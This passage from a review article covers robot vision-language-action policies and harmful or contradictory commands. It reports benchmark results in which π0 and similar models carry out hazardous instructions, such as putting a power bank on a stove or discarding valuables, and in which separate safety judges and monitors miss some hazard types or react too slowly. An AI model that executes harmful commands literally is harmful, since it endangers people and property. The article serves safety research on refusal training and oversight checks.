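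Completing the original task is sometimes reasonable. If a user says that a bowl is to the left of a plate when it is to the right, a sensible person might fetch the bowl anyway. Doing so is harder to justify when a command contradicts itself, but π0.5 completed the original task in 93.8 per cent of those trials, compared with 95.0 per cent under normal commands. Policies in LIBERO often repeat learned behaviour, so the models may not have used the contradictory words at all.

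A prompt that told the models to check the command first didn't work as it had for the planners. It reduced π0-FAST's completion of the original task by 20.8 points under altered commands but by 38.8 points under normal ones, so the extra words seem to have disrupted the policy more than they improved its handling of altered commands. Hou and colleagues cite a more direct remedy by Hsieh and colleagues, who in 2025 trained a VLA to detect false premises and reply with a clarification or correction before acting.

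### Hazardous commands

A robot may also receive a command it can carry out but shouldn't. In *HazardArena* (2026), Chen, Gao and colleagues matched safe tasks with hazardous ones that require nearly the same movements. For example, a robot might put a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a stove in the hazardous one. They trained four VLAs only on safe demonstrations, then tested them on both kinds of task.

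As training made the models better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the hazardous ones. The researchers recorded how often a robot reached the point just before the harm, since a robot that drops the power bank above the stove hasn't refused to put it there. They then trained models on an equal mix of safe demonstrations and automatically generated refusals, in which the robot approaches the workspace but returns to a safe position. The results for π0, in per cent, were:

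| Test and training | Safe task completed | Hazard completed | Reached the point before harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, safe demonstrations only | 36 | 33 | 61 |
| Simulator, with refusals | 36 | 4 | 6 |
| Real arm, safe demonstrations only | 46.0 | 39.6 | Not reported |
| Real arm, with refusals | 47.4 | 0.4 | Not reported |

The tests on the real arm used harmless substitutes, including a soft mannequin in place of a baby. In tasks that involved handing the mannequin an object, π0 completed 89 per cent of safe commands and 82 per cent of hazardous ones. After refusal training, it completed none of the hazardous ones.

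This is strong evidence that a policy can learn to hold back without losing its skills, but weaker evidence that it understands danger, because the refusals in its training data came from the same kinds of scenario as the tests. In the simulator, most of the remaining failures were cases where the safe and hazardous versions looked or sounded alike. A hazard absent from the training data might be equally difficult.

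These errors are closer to the literal genie than those in LIBERO, because the robot carries out the command as worded even though a reasonable person would object. But the user asked for the harm, unlike the user of Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump.

### Knowing and doing

Chen and colleagues also had a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, judge whether commands were hazardous. It flagged an average of 77 per cent of the hazardous commands across seven kinds of hazard, and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the safe ones. It caught all the electrical, fire and privacy hazards. Such a model can therefore recognise many dangers that π0 would cause.

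That comparison involves two different models, so it doesn't establish what π0's own backbone knew. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) measured activity inside VLAs as they processed videos of dangerous situations. The internal response was stronger in the vision and language parts than in the part that generates actions, and the first movements mostly went towards the danger. We would expect this if the knowledge were present but had little effect on the arm. However, the paper cautions that an unusual internal response doesn't prove that a model recognised danger, and changes in the picture also affected the response. The direction of a movement is also hard to interpret without comparing it to a calm version of the same scene.

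If the policy can't decline an instruction, an engineer can add a separate check. Sermanet and colleagues propose a "safety brain", a protected module that would compare every instruction with a constitution before the robot's body received it, though they didn't build the full system. Chen and colleagues tried a simpler version, in which Qwen could replace the policy's actions with a command to hold still. Qwen made its first judgment at the start of the task and updated it about every 20 steps.

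In the simulator, π0 reached the point before harm in 61 per cent of hazardous trials. If such a check missed 23 per cent of hazards, it would reduce that rate to roughly 14 per cent (0.61 × 0.23), assuming the missed hazards are no easier or harder for π0 than the rest. Refusal training reduced the rate to 6 per cent without a second model.

The average also obscures the judge's failure to flag any of the hazards to property, such as throwing away a wallet or ring. On the real arm, π0 completed the command to discard valuables in 41 per cent of trials before refusal training, and a check with this weakness wouldn't have stopped it. KnowNo's approach of asking the user suits this case better than a flat refusal, because people sometimes do want to throw away an old wallet.

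A check on the command can't detect a harm that depends on how the robot moves. "Bring me the knife" may be a reasonable request, but the robot can carry the knife with its blade towards someone. It can also tip a full glass on the way to the table or knock over a vase. In *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark with 13 safety categories, models often completed their tasks unsafely. Changes to the layout or the camera image made the models much less safe, while ordinary changes in wording had far less effect.

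Preventing these harms requires a fast check that continues during the movement. On ASIMOV-2.0's videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to intervene was accurate to within half a second in only 56 per cent of cases. An arm travelling at half a metre per second covers 25 cm in half a second. Smaller models can respond sooner, but Jindal and colleagues found that they were generally worse at recognising danger. Conventional limits on speed and force react quickly and can soften a collision, but they don't distinguish a knife from a spoon.
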